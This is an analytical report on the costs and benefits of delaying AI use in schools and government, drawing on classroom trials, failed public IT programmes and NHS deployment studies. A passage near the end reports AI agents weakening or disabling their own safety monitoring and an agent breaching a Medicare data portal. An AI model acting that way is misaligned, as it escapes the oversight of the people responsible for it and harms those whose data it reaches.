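Two English trials tested AI as a tool for teachers. The first, described in EEF's *Teachers using ChatGPT*, involved 259 science teachers in 68 secondary schools. One group used ChatGPT with a guide, and the other planned lessons without generative AI. According to the evaluator, the National Foundation for Educational Research (NFER), the ChatGPT group spent 56 minutes a week on planning and the other group spent 82, a saving of 31%. NFER detected no fall in the quality of lesson plans. Its report *ChatGPT in lesson preparation* says teachers typically used the saved time for other planning or teaching tasks or to reduce their workload.

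The second trial, in autumn 2025, tested Aila, a planning assistant from Oak National Academy, with 464 primary teachers. EEF's *AI tool reduced primary teachers’ lesson planning time by a quarter* reports an average saving of 49 minutes a week. That would be 32 hours per teacher over a 39-week school year, but this is probably too high because use declined during the ten-week trial. The comparison group could use other AI tools, so 49 minutes may understate the saving compared with no AI.

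As in government offices, the value of this time depends on how people use it. In schools, the tool may also change what pupils learn. Walker and colleagues describe a trial in which 193 Turkish teachers either received a GPT-4o assistant for a semester or carried on as usual. Teachers with the assistant mostly used it to produce materials, which they changed very little. Their pupils became less motivated and less confident, although nobody had told them about the AI. Exam scores did not change on average, but fell among pupils of lower-performing teachers.

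### Turning a test score into money

None of these trials measured what pupils went on to earn. An analyst who wants a value in money has to assume a link between test scores and later pay:

**Value for one year group = pupils × gain in SD × share of the gain that lasts × rise in pay per SD × discounted lifetime pay**

This example assumes a year group of 100,000 pupils aged 12, who will each earn an average of £30,000 a year in today's prices from age 20 to 65. At a discount rate of 3%, those earnings are worth about £580,000 per pupil now. If a pupil who scores 1 SD higher earns 10% more throughout working life, the gain is worth £58,000 per pupil, or £5.8bn for the year group. The pay and the 10% are illustrative assumptions, and halving either would halve every figure in the table.

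| Tool and comparison | Gain from one year or programme | Value if the whole gain lasts | Value if a quarter lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan Academy with Khanmigo, all assigned pupils | 0.06 SD | £350m | £87m |
| The same, pupils who take part all year | 0.14 SD | £810m | £200m |
| Khanmigo's contribution, if practice without AI works equally well | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tutor CoPilot, projected over a full year | 0.024 SD | £140m | £35m |
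| Teacher-led AI lessons, with the effect from Sierra Leone | 0.258 SD | £1.5bn | £370m |
| An invented chatbot that lowers scores | −0.1 SD | −£580m | −£145m |

Analysts can easily overstate how much higher scores raise pay. Pupils with high scores often have richer parents or work harder, so they would probably earn more even without the extra marks. Employers and universities also use scores to rank applicants. If a higher score only gets one pupil a job that another would have had, the country as a whole does not gain. Many trials also test exactly what the pupils have just practised. It would be wrong to put the 0.28 SD from Contractor and Reyes's short test into the formula as if the students had improved in every subject.

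If teacher support costs £100 per pupil, or £10m for the year group, and a quarter of the gain lasts, it has to raise scores by only 0.007 SD to pay for itself. But the support has to improve learning as well as use. Oreopoulos and Low note that in the literacy trial with very low use, adding human tutors to encourage pupils raised the time they spent but not their achievement.

### From a yearly gain to a cost of delay

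The trials measure the effect of using a tool rather than the loss from getting it later, and Public First's estimate for a five-year delay covers the whole economy. The cost of delay for schools can be estimated from trial results, but the estimate depends heavily on how learning gains change over time.

Suppose a tool adds 0.06 SD each year, and secondary school lasts five years. If gains never fade, every pupil loses 0.06 SD by the time they leave because of a one-year delay. If half of any gain disappears each year, pupils in their final year during the delay still lose 0.06 SD, but those in their first year lose only 0.004 SD, because most of what they missed would have faded by the time they left. Across the five year groups, the total loss is 61% smaller. Fade-out reduces both the loss from delay and the value of the tool.

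If skills build on each other, the pattern reverses and delay hurts the youngest pupils most, because a pupil who learns to read a year earlier can learn more from every later lesson. Which pupils should get a tool first, when a government can only introduce it gradually, therefore depends on whether skills build in this way. Trials that last a few weeks cannot show whether they do.

### What else the money could buy

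One-to-one or small-group tutoring by people has a much longer record. Oreopoulos and Low estimate its average effect at about 0.3 SD and report that intensive programmes often cost several thousand dollars per pupil a year. Khan Academy with Khanmigo costs about $15 (£12) per pupil, or £1.2m for the hypothetical year group of 100,000. At £2,400 per pupil, the same money would buy human tutoring for 500 pupils. If the whole gain lasts, tutoring them would be worth £8.7m, compared with £350m from giving the whole year group the software.

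This comparison favours the software by a factor of 40, although the $15 probably leaves out the cost of the staff who supervise the sessions. But a school can get much of the benefit without a chatbot, since ordinary maths practice software has raised scores by 0.05 to 0.20 SD in earlier trials. If a government delays approval of the AI tutor but lets schools use such software in the meantime, pupils may lose almost nothing.

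Cheap software also cannot replace human tutoring for a pupil who is far behind and needs a gain of 0.3 SD. On the same assumptions, tutoring is worth £17,400 per pupil if the whole gain lasts and £4,350 if a quarter does, so it would pay for itself in both cases. The difficulty is finding enough tutors and the money to pay them. AI would help most if it made the available tutors more effective or allowed each to teach more pupils.

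Tutor CoPilot costs about $20 per tutor a year, while Wang and colleagues cite an estimate of at least $4,800 per teacher for a coaching programme. A district could equip 240 tutors for a year for the price of coaching one teacher. But good coaching may improve a teacher's lessons for years, and the Tutor CoPilot trial did not compare the tool with coaching.

In a Brazilian trial with about 19,000 pupils in 178 schools, automated feedback improved essays, and adding human graders produced no further gain, according to Walker and colleagues. The system predates ChatGPT, so schools could have had this benefit without waiting for a modern chatbot.

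Because these tools are so cheap, lesson time is often scarcer than money. In Tennessee, practice with Khanmigo replaced other remedial work instead of adding to it. A pupil who spends half an hour a week with an AI tutor cannot spend that time with a teacher. Schools therefore lose lesson time when they adopt a poor tool early, just as they do when they wait too long for a good one.

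## Failed and harmful public IT programmes

Trials measure what a system does once people are using it, but a government first has to put it into use. Some large public IT programmes have cost several times their budget and delivered little. Others ran largely as designed and harmed the people they dealt with. The best-documented cases provide much of the evidence for the implementation failure rate and the expected harm, two inputs to the cost of delay, though few of these cases involved AI.

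### What three programmes cost and delivered

England's health service began the National Programme for IT in 2002 to introduce electronic patient records in every NHS trust, along with shared services such as email and digital X-rays. In 2008 the National Audit Office, which audits government spending, estimated the full cost at £12.7bn and expected the patient records to arrive four years late. By March 2011 the NHS had spent £6.4bn of a planned £11.4bn, according to the office's report *The National Programme for IT in the NHS* (2011). That year Amyas Morse, the head of the office, said the NHS was getting far fewer systems than planned while the health department paid contractors almost the same amount (National Audit Office). The government broke up the programme soon afterwards.

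The Department of Health's *Final benefits statement for programmes previously managed under the National Programme* (2013) reports that the programmes had produced £3.7bn of benefits by March 2012. It forecasts £10.7bn of benefits over the life of the systems, against costs of £9.8bn. Both forecasts exclude Lorenzo, a patient record system whose contract the government was renegotiating. A national email service replaced 1,482 local ones, and digital storage of X-rays and scans cut the average time between taking an image and completing the report from 144 hours to 42. But local patient records, a central part of the plan, had produced only £0.5bn of benefits.

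The National Audit Office's *Review of the final benefits statement* reported that about two-thirds of the benefits were still to come, and 98% in three of the component programmes. The forecast surplus would have disappeared if 13% of the remaining benefits had failed to arrive. In response to such doubts, the Department of Health said that health record systems in other countries had taken up to seven years to show significant benefits, so an early verdict can also be too harsh.

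In 2009 Canada's government decided to replace the 40-year-old system it used to pay 290,000 employees. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018) describes a budget of C$310m, half of it for new software called Phoenix. The government expected to save about C$70m a year, largely by employing fewer pay advisers. In 2012 the supplier, IBM, said the software would cost C$274m instead of the approved C$155m. Rather than ask for more money, the executives in charge removed or postponed more than 100 functions, including retroactive pay, and shortened the gap between the two stages of the launch from seven months to two.

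In June 2015, executives cancelled a pilot of Phoenix in one department because the system had major defects and they could not reschedule the pilot without delaying the launch. The system went live in early 2016. In April 2017, about 51% of employees had an error in their pay.

The Canadian Press' *Top public servants unanimously opposed ‘big bang’ pay switchover for public service* (2025) reports that Alex Benay, a senior official, said fixing the problems with the Phoenix pay system had cost more than C$5bn. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Modernizing the Pay System* (2026) gives a preliminary estimate of more than C$4.2bn for its replacement, Dayforce, which excludes some important costs. Phoenix has improved in the meantime. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts* (2026) reports that pay accuracy reached 98.4% at the end of 2025,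 but 92,000 transactions had been waiting for more than a year in March 2026.

The repair bill equals more than 70 years of the expected savings. Postponing the launch by a year to run the pilot would have cost C$70m in savings, so the delay would have been worthwhile if it lowered the chance of a C$5bn failure by 1.4 percentage points. Even if the extra year had also cost as much as the entire software budget, the threshold would have been 4.5 points. This calculation relies on hindsight, since nobody in 2015 was predicting a C$5bn bill, but the executives did know about the defects.

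Birmingham City Council switched to Oracle software for finance, payroll and other office work in April 2022. It had budgeted £19m, but *IT woes to cost Birmingham City Council more than £90m* (Eichler, 2025) reports that its auditors expected the final cost to exceed that by at least £90m. Local Government Lawyer quotes the auditors as finding that the failure contributed to a breakdown of financial control lasting into a third financial year. Computer Weekly's *Auditor* adds that the auditors did not expect a working finance system until at least 2026.

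*Value for money and accountability*, a University of Sheffield report by Brackley and Leaver (2024), gives a higher estimate of £216.5m. The journalist Lindsay Clark (2024), in *City council faces £216.5M loss over Oracle system debacle*, notes that the council had also cancelled savings built into its financial plans, which probably explains part of the gap. The auditors, Grant Thornton (2024), called the Sheffield report inaccurate and misleading about their role.

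| Programme | Planned cost | Later cost | Benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHS National Programme for IT | £12.7bn (2008 estimate) | £9.8bn for a reduced programme, without Lorenzo | £3.7bn by March 2012, £10.7bn forecast in total |
| Phoenix | C$310m | More than C$5bn in repairs, plus a replacement | C$70m a year expected, but less efficient than the old system in 2018 |
| Birmingham's Oracle system | £19m | About £109m or more | Planned savings cancelled |

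### Programmes that worked

Auditors write at length about disasters, so a list drawn from their reports makes public IT look worse than it is. After Brexit, EU citizens living in Britain had to apply to stay. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology credits the EU Settlement Scheme with automating residence checks for more than 6 million people "at record pace". The Home Office could check applications against tax and benefit records that other departments already held, and policy and technology staff worked together. In another success, GOV.UK replaced 1,882 government websites within three years.

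The department chose these examples while making a case for digitisation, and it did not publish their costs alongside them. To estimate how often projects go wrong, an analyst needs a large sample that includes unremarkable projects. The department also found that technology programmes were 60% more likely than other major projects to be rated "Red", meaning that successful delivery is highly at risk.

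### Why a few projects dominate the average cost

*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) compared actual and estimated costs for 4,677 IT projects completed between 2002 and 2014. More than half were public projects, mostly American. The median project cost what its managers had estimated, and projects finished under budget about as often as over it. But on average, projects cost 1.8 times their estimates. The median public project also matched its estimate, while public projects on average cost 2.1 times theirs.

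A small group of extreme cases explains the difference. The most extreme was a minor software change that was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000, about 280 times as much. In an average of ratios, this one project counts as much as 280 projects that met their budgets. A single large project can also make up much of total spending. One company's project cost $8.7bn, or 15% of the $56.5bn spent on the whole sample, although no private project had an estimate above $216m.

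The researchers found that the most expensive overruns follow a power law, in which very large values are rare but far more common than under a bell curve. For a project that costs more than twice its estimate, the chance that the ratio of actual to estimated cost exceeds x is:

**(x ÷ 2)⁻¹·³**

Of the projects that cost more than twice their estimate, about 41% therefore cost more than four times the estimate and 12% more than ten times. On average, projects in this group cost 2 × 1.3 ÷ 0.3, or about 8.7, times their estimate. The group's 495 projects make up 10.6% of the sample. The paper gives the share as 26.5%, which is incompatible with an overall average of 1.8. Multiplying 10.6% by 8.7 gives 0.92, so about a tenth of the projects account for about half of the overall average. The others must average about 0.99, which means that as a group they had no overrun.

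Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that overruns become extreme because the parts of an IT system depend on each other. They simulated projects with 300 components. About half the components had no links to others, and one had links to 75. When a random component went over budget, the overrun spread to everything connected to it. Total costs over 5,000 runs followed a similar curve. The simulation shows that the explanation is possible, but the researchers built in the highly connected components and allowed the first overrun to be enormous.

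The data probably understate the risk. Only 29 of the 367 firms the researchers contacted agreed to take part, and firms with good records may have been more willing. The sample also leaves out cancelled projects. In Beyond the Vote's *Public Accounts Committee* (2026), a transcript of a parliamentary hearing, the MP Rupert Lowe says, for example, that Britain's statistics office spent £240m on a data system before shelving it.

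A database of cost overruns also omits costs that arise after delivery. Phoenix's managers cut its functions to fit the budget, so such a database could have recorded the project as a success on the day it went live.

### Forecasting from similar projects

Reference class forecasting predicts a project's outcome from the record of similar projects instead of from its own plan. A forecaster chooses a class of past projects, finds the distribution of their outcomes, and places the new project within it. The method grew out of research by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people planning a task concentrate on its details and neglect how long similar tasks took. Birmingham's auditor, Mark Stocks, told councillors "there was an optimism bias" when they asked why the council had gone live with an incomplete system, according to Computer Weekly.

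Suppose a department expects to spend £50m setting up a system that will then yield £12m a year, after running costs, for ten years. At a discount rate of 3%, the yearly benefits are worth £102m today. The table applies the distribution found by Flyvbjerg and colleagues to the set-up cost, which for simplicity all falls at the start.

| Forecast of set-up cost | Expected set-up cost | Expected benefits | Net value | Cost of postponing everything by a year |
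|---|---|---|---|---|
| The department's plan, which is also the median outcome | £50m | £102m | £52m | £1.5m |
| Average outcome, 1.8 times the plan | £90m | £102m | £12m | £0.4m |
| Department stops any project that reaches double its budget | £55m | £92m | £37m | £1.1m |

The plan is accurate for a typical project but far too optimistic for a government that runs hundreds. At the public-sector average of 2.1, the set-up cost is £105m and the project loses £3m, so postponing it saves a little money.

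The last row shows the expected value if the department abandons the 10.6% of projects that reach double their budget and gets nothing from them. This is still three times the expected value of paying whatever each project ends up costing. Few governments find it easy to abandon these projects, because by the time costs have doubled, staff may depend on the new system and the old one may be gone, as happened with Phoenix.

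Choosing the reference class is the hardest step. A department buying an AI assistant could compare it with payroll replacements or with new email subscriptions and get very different forecasts. The average cost overrun is also unstable when the distribution has such a long tail, because a single new disaster can shift it. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that for part of the tail no meaningful average exists. Reporting the chance of exceeding double or ten times the budget is more reliable than reporting a single expected cost.

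### Three systems that made false accusations

Australia's Robodebt scheme was used from 2015 to 2019 to identify people who had been overpaid benefits. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office held yearly totals. The scheme divided a person's yearly income by 26 and treated the result as their income in every fortnight.

For example, someone earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, loses the job and claims benefits for the second half. They correctly report no income while claiming. Averaging assigns them an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when they claimed benefits, so the scheme sends them a debt notice. They then have to prove the debt wrong, often with payslips from years earlier.

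Under the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government unlawfully claimed about A$1.7bn from some 433,000 people. It later refunded what they had paid and agreed to A$112m in compensation, and a further A$475m in a 2025 settlement. A Royal Commission, which reported in 2023, heard evidence about people who killed themselves after receiving debt notices. The government had expected to save about A$4.7bn, but the commission found that the scheme cost roughly A$565m more than it saved.

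In 2013, Michigan introduced MiDAS, a system to detect fraud in unemployment insurance. MiDAS compared claims with employers' records and sent claimants a questionnaire when the two did not match. If a claimant did not reply in time, the system could find them guilty of fraud without staff reviewing the case. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people no longer checked. The penalty was four times the disputed benefit, and the state collected it from wages and tax refunds.

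Michigan later reviewed the fraud findings from the system's first two years. It found that 85% of the 40,195 fully automated findings were wrong, as were 44% of the 22,589 in which staff had played some part, for a total of about 44,000 false findings. Human involvement may have prevented many errors, although the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. Still, the 44% error rate shows how little protection a human check can give. The state refunded about $21m and in 2022 agreed to a separate $20m settlement.

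In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as having abused childcare benefits. A missing signature or a small unpaid contribution could lead to a demand to repay a full year's benefits, often more than €10,000. From 2013 the authority selected applications for checks using a risk model trained on earlier cases, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant was Dutch. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, each of whom receives at least €30,000.

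| System | People or cases affected | Error rate | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | About 433,000 people | No legal basis for any debt resting on averaging alone | Data matching and division |
| MiDAS | About 44,000 false fraud findings | 85% when fully automated, 44% with staff involved | Fixed rules |
| Dutch childcare benefits | More than 40,000 parents | No single rate, because officials made the final decisions | A risk model that learned from data, plus manual decisions |

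### Faults of law, management and automation

Only the Dutch system used machine learning, and better software would not have prevented most of the harm there. Officials and courts believed the law required parents to repay the whole benefit after a small mistake, and the highest administrative court upheld this reading until 2019. Even with a perfectly accurate model, parents who had made trivial errors would still have received ruinous bills. The automation itself was at fault in how it singled out parents for suspicion, partly by nationality.

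Robodebt's central fault was legal, because it used averaged incomes when Australian law based benefits on actual fortnightly income. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging would need a change in the law. Officials had sometimes averaged incomes by hand before, but automation removed the work of contacting employers and raised the number of cases from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

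In Michigan, the rule that treated silence as fraud was a design fault, and managers made it worse by laying off about a third of the agency's staff after introducing MiDAS. The EU Settlement Scheme also compared people's claims with tax records, but if the Home Office found no record, it asked the applicant for other documents instead of presuming they had lied.

The value of a delay therefore depends on what officials do with it. A year of testing could have revealed MiDAS's errors, because checking a few hundred findings by hand would have been enough. More testing of Robodebt's code would have confirmed that it divided by 26 correctly, so a delay would have helped only if it had made ministers and senior officials act on the legal advice.

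These cases also show that an estimate should list fraud savings separately. When the state recovers an overpayment, money moves from a claimant to taxpayers. The budget improves, but society gains little apart from lower administrative costs and any deterrent effect. British ministers expected £6bn of the £45bn to come from reducing fraud and error. If the systems arrive late, that £6bn should not count in full as a loss to society.

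### How a scandal delays later systems

A harmful system can delay better ones that follow it. In 2014, NHS England postponed care.data, a plan to copy GP records into a central database, amid public anger that an NHS body had sold hospital records for use by insurers. The government closed the scheme in 2016. When the NHS announced a similar collection of GP records in 2021, more than a million people opted out in about a month, and the public's reaction led the government to suspend the start date before the scheme had collected any data.

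Phoenix had a similar effect inside the Canadian government. The government had moved all 101 departments and agencies to Phoenix within two months. Senior officials unanimously opposed switching everyone to its replacement at once, according to The Canadian Press. The government will move departments to the replacement, Dayforce, in stages starting in 2027–28, and will pay to run both systems in the meantime. It planned to finish by 2034 but has since shortened the schedule by three years, which the Office of the Auditor General of Canada warns could create new risks.

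Some of this caution is a sensible response to what went wrong. Public Services and Procurement Canada says it is following the recommendations of an independent review of Phoenix. An analyst should separate delay that lowers the risk of another failure from delay caused only by fear of the subject, though the two can look the same from outside.

The risk of a backlash can be included in the calculation. Suppose launching a system this year instead of next gains £100m, worth £97m today, and a scandal would halt the system for the following five years, losing benefits worth £445m. If a year of preparation lowered the chance of such a scandal by 10 percentage points, the expected saving would be £44m, a little under half the cost of the delay. The year of preparation would break even if it lowered the chance by 22 points. These figures exclude harm to the people affected and the setbacks a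 serious scandal could cause in other departments.

### Whether the record applies to modern AI

One reason for optimism is that AI tools can cost much less to try. Phoenix and the National Programme for IT took years to develop before anyone could use them, whereas a department can buy a few hundred licences for an AI assistant, try it for three months and cancel, which makes it much easier to stop before costs double. If Flyvbjerg and colleagues are right about what causes extreme overruns, a drafting assistant should rarely have one, because it has few connections to other systems. AI tools do sometimes fail to reach users, as chest-imaging software did in some NHS trusts, but a small failed pilot costs far less than a failed payroll system.

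Buying off-the-shelf products also avoids some older mistakes. Phoenix has hundreds of customisations, while Dayforce will need nine extensions, which the supplier maintains. A department that keeps its data and instructions separate from the AI model can replace a poor model without rebuilding the service. Canada also uses AI to help clear Phoenix's backlog.

These advantages shrink as AI takes on more valuable work. An agent that decides claims and changes payments has to connect to the same old databases as any other system, and each connection gives an error another way to spread. A successful pilot of a drafting tool is weak evidence about such an agent because it never tested those connections. The Phoenix and Birmingham failures would be a better reference class for the agent than a trial of Copilot.

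Reliance on suppliers makes replacement harder. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology found that 55% of the public sector's digital spending in 2023 went on contractors, consultants and managed services. Only 28% of survey respondents thought their organisation could monitor and manage its suppliers properly. Suppliers also withdraw old AI models within a few years, so a department has to repeat its tests even if it would prefer to keep its system unchanged.

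The errors may also be harder to find. Robodebt made the same mistake every time, and anyone with a payslip and a calculator could demonstrate it. A language model may treat two nearly identical cases differently. This could keep one mistake from affecting hundreds of thousands of people in the same way, but it also makes it harder for a court or auditor to identify everyone who deserves compensation.

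AI agents have also acted in ways their developers did not intend. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents by mid-October 2026. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) describes agents that took routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. Older software, such as a payroll program, can make errors but does not switch off the checks on its own work, so an estimate for agents needs to allow for harm that does not appear in the record of older software.

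An analyst cannot calculate a failure rate from the nineteen cases, because nobody has published how many tasks the agents completed without trouble. A government that waits to use agents is still exposed to the risk. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor. Delaying the government's own use of agents would not have prevented the breach, so an analyst should count only the harm that a delay would avoid.

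## What actually causes the delay

A safety rule delays deployment only by the time it adds to the critical path, the chain of steps that determines the earliest possible start date. A hospital that starts using an AI system a year late may have spent part of that year on safety checks, but the checks may not have caused the delay, because other work done at the same time may have taken just as long.

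### The critical path

Suppose a hospital needs twelve months to connect an AI system to its patient records, and a six-month safety review runs at the same time. Removing the review would save no time, because the hospital would still have to wait twelve months for the connection before it could use the system.

The result changes if the review starts later. Reviewers may want to test the system on the hospital's own patients, for example, which they can't do until the link works.

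| When the six-month review begins | System starts | Start without a review | Delay caused by the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | Month 12 | Month 12 | None |
| After nine months | Month 15 | Month 12 | 3 months |
| When the data link is finished | Month 18 | Month 12 | 6 months |

The calculation is the same in each case:

**Delay caused by safety work = start date with the safety work − start date without it**

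For a system worth £100m a year with a fixed end date, the same review therefore costs between nothing and about £50m. Starting the review earlier could save as much time as removing it.

The delays caused by different steps don't always add up to the total delay. If the data link and the review each took twelve months and ran in parallel, removing only one would save no time, but removing both would save a year. The delay a step causes also changes as other steps get faster. If the review took six months and the hospital cut the data link from twelve months to four, the review would become the longer step, and removing it would save two months. Safety work could therefore account for more of the delay as governments improve their computer systems, even if the checks take no longer.

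In *An Old Challenge in the New Era*, a paper for the Productivity Institute, Hoskins (2025) applies similar reasoning to public services in general. If a police force has too few detectives, improving another part of the justice system will do little to bring more cases to court.

### The NHS chest-imaging programme

The most detailed evidence on delay comes from a £21m programme that NHS England launched in July 2023. It funded AI tools for chest X-rays and CT scans in 66 of England's 124 acute trusts, which run general hospitals. The trusts belonged to 12 regional imaging networks, and each network chose a tool for all its trusts. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, 2025) covers ten of the networks, three of them in depth. It draws on interviews with 51 people, observations of 57 meetings and other activities,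 and 166 documents.

NHS England expected the networks to sign contracts by November 2023 and hospitals to start using the tools in December. The three networks studied in depth took much longer.

| Network | Contract signed | Months late | Tools in clinical use | Months from contract to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | March 2024 | 4 | September–December 2024 | 6–9 |
| B | May 2024 | 6 | July–December 2024 | 2–7 |
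| C | September 2024 | 10 | January 2025 | 4 |

Across the programme, 24 of the 66 trusts were using the tools by November 2024 and 43 by June 2025. That left 23 without clinical use a year and a half after the planned start.

The plan allowed only five months from launch to first use, and one month from contract to use. No network studied in depth came close to meeting it, so the plan was probably never feasible. To estimate the cost of delay, an analyst should compare the actual dates with the earliest realistic ones rather than the dates NHS England announced.

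Much of the delay arose before anyone signed a contract. Each network received between four and nine bids, which panels of radiologists, IT specialists and other staff had to score alongside their normal work during a busy winter. Some panel members were not confident they could tell the bids apart. Losing suppliers then questioned the decisions, and some brought legal challenges. The networks also had no authority to sign contracts for their trusts, which added several weeks.

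Medical device regulation probably did not delay these contracts, because suppliers had to show before bidding that they met the requirements of the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, the UK's device regulator.

After signing, hospitals had to connect the tools to their radiology records and image archives. Trusts within a network often used different systems, so staff had to repeat the work for each one. One network had already standardised its systems and avoided this. Another used the programme to move its trusts to a shared image archive, which delayed the AI but could make later tools easier to install. Anyone estimating the cost of that delay should subtract any such benefit.

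*Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease* (Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues, 2026) reports that some networks made other improvements while they prepared for the AI, such as standardising the codes in radiologists' reports. Some of these changes were already reducing backlogs and waiting times for results before the AI was in use, so the counterfactual should include those gains.

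An estimate can also wrongly count late hospitals as failures. Sarkar and colleagues counted the 23 trusts as failures when estimating NHS savings, but the number of trusts using the tools had risen by 19 in the previous seven months, so some of the 23 were probably just late. By mid-2026 X-ray tools were operating in half of England's NHS trusts, and the government planned to reach the rest by 2029, according to *AI rollout targets faster lung cancer diagnosis*. An analyst who includes late trusts in the failure rate and also gives them a later start date counts the same lost months twice.

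### Old systems, data, skills and money

Surveys and inquiries covering the rest of government describe similar obstacles. The National Audit Office's *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) reports on a survey that 87 public bodies answered in autumn 2023. Only 37% had deployed AI, typically for one or two purposes, though 70% were piloting or planning it. Difficulty recruiting or keeping staff with AI skills was a barrier for 70%. A year earlier, government had more than 4,000 vacancies for digital and data staff, with contractors and other temporary workers filling about a third of such roles in the civil service.

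The adoption figure is now out of date, but the obstacles remain. The Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who examine public spending, covers old technology, poor data, skills, procurement and public trust in *Use of AI in government* (2025). Computing's *Legacy tech is blocking UK government’s AI plans, says watchdog* reports the committee's finding that 21 of the government's 72 highest-risk old systems still had no funding for repairs. Sanchez-Graells's *New UK report on Use of AI in Government contains exportable lessons* notes that the committee also found no systematic way for departments to learn from each other's pilots. A department may therefore spend months discovering a problem that another has already solved.

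In 2026 the National Audit Office was still warning that old systems and poor cost data made it harder to use AI and to track any savings, according to Global Government Forum's *Watchdog sets out biggest challenges facing UK government finance teams*. Emily Middleton, a senior official, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee of "serious fragmentation" in digital spending across departments and public bodies.

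These surveys and inquiries show how common each obstacle is, but not how many months of delay it adds. A department may name skills, data and legal risk as barriers when only one of them determines its start date.

Which obstacle matters most also depends on the tool. Yang and Goldenfein (2025), in *Does AI really boost productivity at work?*, report interviews with 12 officials in the Australian state of Victoria who buy, use or manage AI. Off-the-shelf assistants could summarise meetings with little preparation. A call-centre chatbot or a search tool for internal documents needed well-organised data, and few organisations had invested enough in theirs. One official said "data is the hard work". Smaller agencies also struggled to pay to run and maintain the tools. Twelve interviews from a continuing study cannot show how common these problems are, but they suggest that what holds up deployment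 differs between tools. If a department can switch on a meeting assistant in a week, a six-month privacy review causes almost the whole delay. The same review may add no delay to a chatbot project that needs a year of work on data, if the two can run at the same time.

Hoskins argues that the underlying causes are mostly institutional. Politicians get credit for announcing new projects and little for maintaining old systems or training staff, so they tend to neglect the work that would make later projects quicker. The Police National Computer, for example, has been running since 1974. This plausibly explains why the same obstacles keep returning, though Hoskins bases the argument on earlier research and case studies, not on measured delays.

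Spending approval can also delay a project. HM Treasury's *Performance Review of Digital Spend* (2025) found that every digital investment went through the same business case process, whatever its size or risk. Officials thought this suited large programmes but was too much for small changes. For generative AI, the process could require benefit forecasts that nobody was yet able to make. The Treasury has begun testing staged funding, in which a team receives more money as it shows progress, and wants all departments to be able to use it by the 2027 Spending Review.

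Interviewees blamed much of the burden on departments' own internal checks and less on the Treasury's requirements. That conclusion suits the Treasury and rests on only 18 survey responses, 35 workshop participants and 21 interviews. The checks mainly concern value for money, so simplifying them for a small pilot could let it start sooner without removing any safety test. For a large programme, the same checks may prevent a failure like Phoenix.

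### Where safety checks and regulation add time

The best evidence that assurance delays useful systems comes from the local approvals in the chest-imaging programme. Each trust had to approve the tool's clinical safety and its use of patient data. Trusts had their own forms and procedures, and many would not or could not process paperwork in another format. A network therefore could not prepare one set of documents for all its trusts, even though they were buying the same product.

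Some local differences justify a local check. For example, a tool may work well but send its results to the wrong screen in a hospital with different software. It is harder to defend repeating the parts of the review that concern the product itself, because the product is the same in every hospital.

Repeated checks use staff time, but they don't always delay the launch. If ten trusts each spend a month on the same review and all begin together, they use ten months of work but only one month passes. The delay grows when the same few people have to help with every review. If one specialist had to support the ten reviews one after another, the last trust would wait ten months for its review to finish. In the chest-imaging programme, supplier staff often attended local meetings, and some network managers had to coordinate several trusts with little time to spare.

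Ramsay and colleagues found that some governance groups met infrequently, which delayed final approval. If a committee meets every two months, an application that is ready on a random day waits a month on average to be discussed. If the committee asks for a correction, the applicant waits another two months. One trust avoided such a wait by having its clinical safety officer assess the hazards during an extended project meeting.

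Unclear rules can cause delay even when complying with them would be quick. Some bodies told the National Audit Office that the range of guidance was hard to navigate and that they did not know where to get a definitive answer. About 70% of survey respondents said central support on legal risks was very important, and 63% said the same about privacy, data protection and cyber security. Only 30% had risk and quality checks that explicitly covered AI. Formal AI checks could not have been the main obstacle in most of the other bodies, but some projects may have stalled because nobody knew which checks to apply.

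Device approval adds nothing to a hospital's delay when the tool is already on the market, because approval was complete before the hospital decided to buy. It may be the longest step for a new tool, or for an update that needs fresh approval. The chest-imaging programme cannot be used to estimate how much patients lose in these cases, because suppliers without the necessary approval could not take part.

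Safety rules can also reduce a system's benefit without delaying its launch. In the chest-imaging programme, staff had to finish their own reading of a scan before looking at the AI's result. This limited how much reading time the tools could save but did not postpone the launch. The lost benefit belongs in the estimate of yearly value, not in the cost of delay.

### The postponed rules of the EU AI Act

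The EU's AI Act places extra duties on "high-risk" systems, including many used in employment, education and law enforcement. These duties were due to apply from August 2026 to stand-alone systems and from August 2027 to systems built into regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those in products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment has been in force since 27 July 2026.

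The EU postponed the duties partly because the technical standards, which are meant to show companies how to meet the law's requirements, were late. The amendment published by the Council of the European Union cites their "delayed preparation". Without the standards, a supplier could spend months preparing for the law and still not know whether it had done enough. Regulation could plausibly slow adoption in this way, and finishing the standards sooner would have helped without weakening the law.

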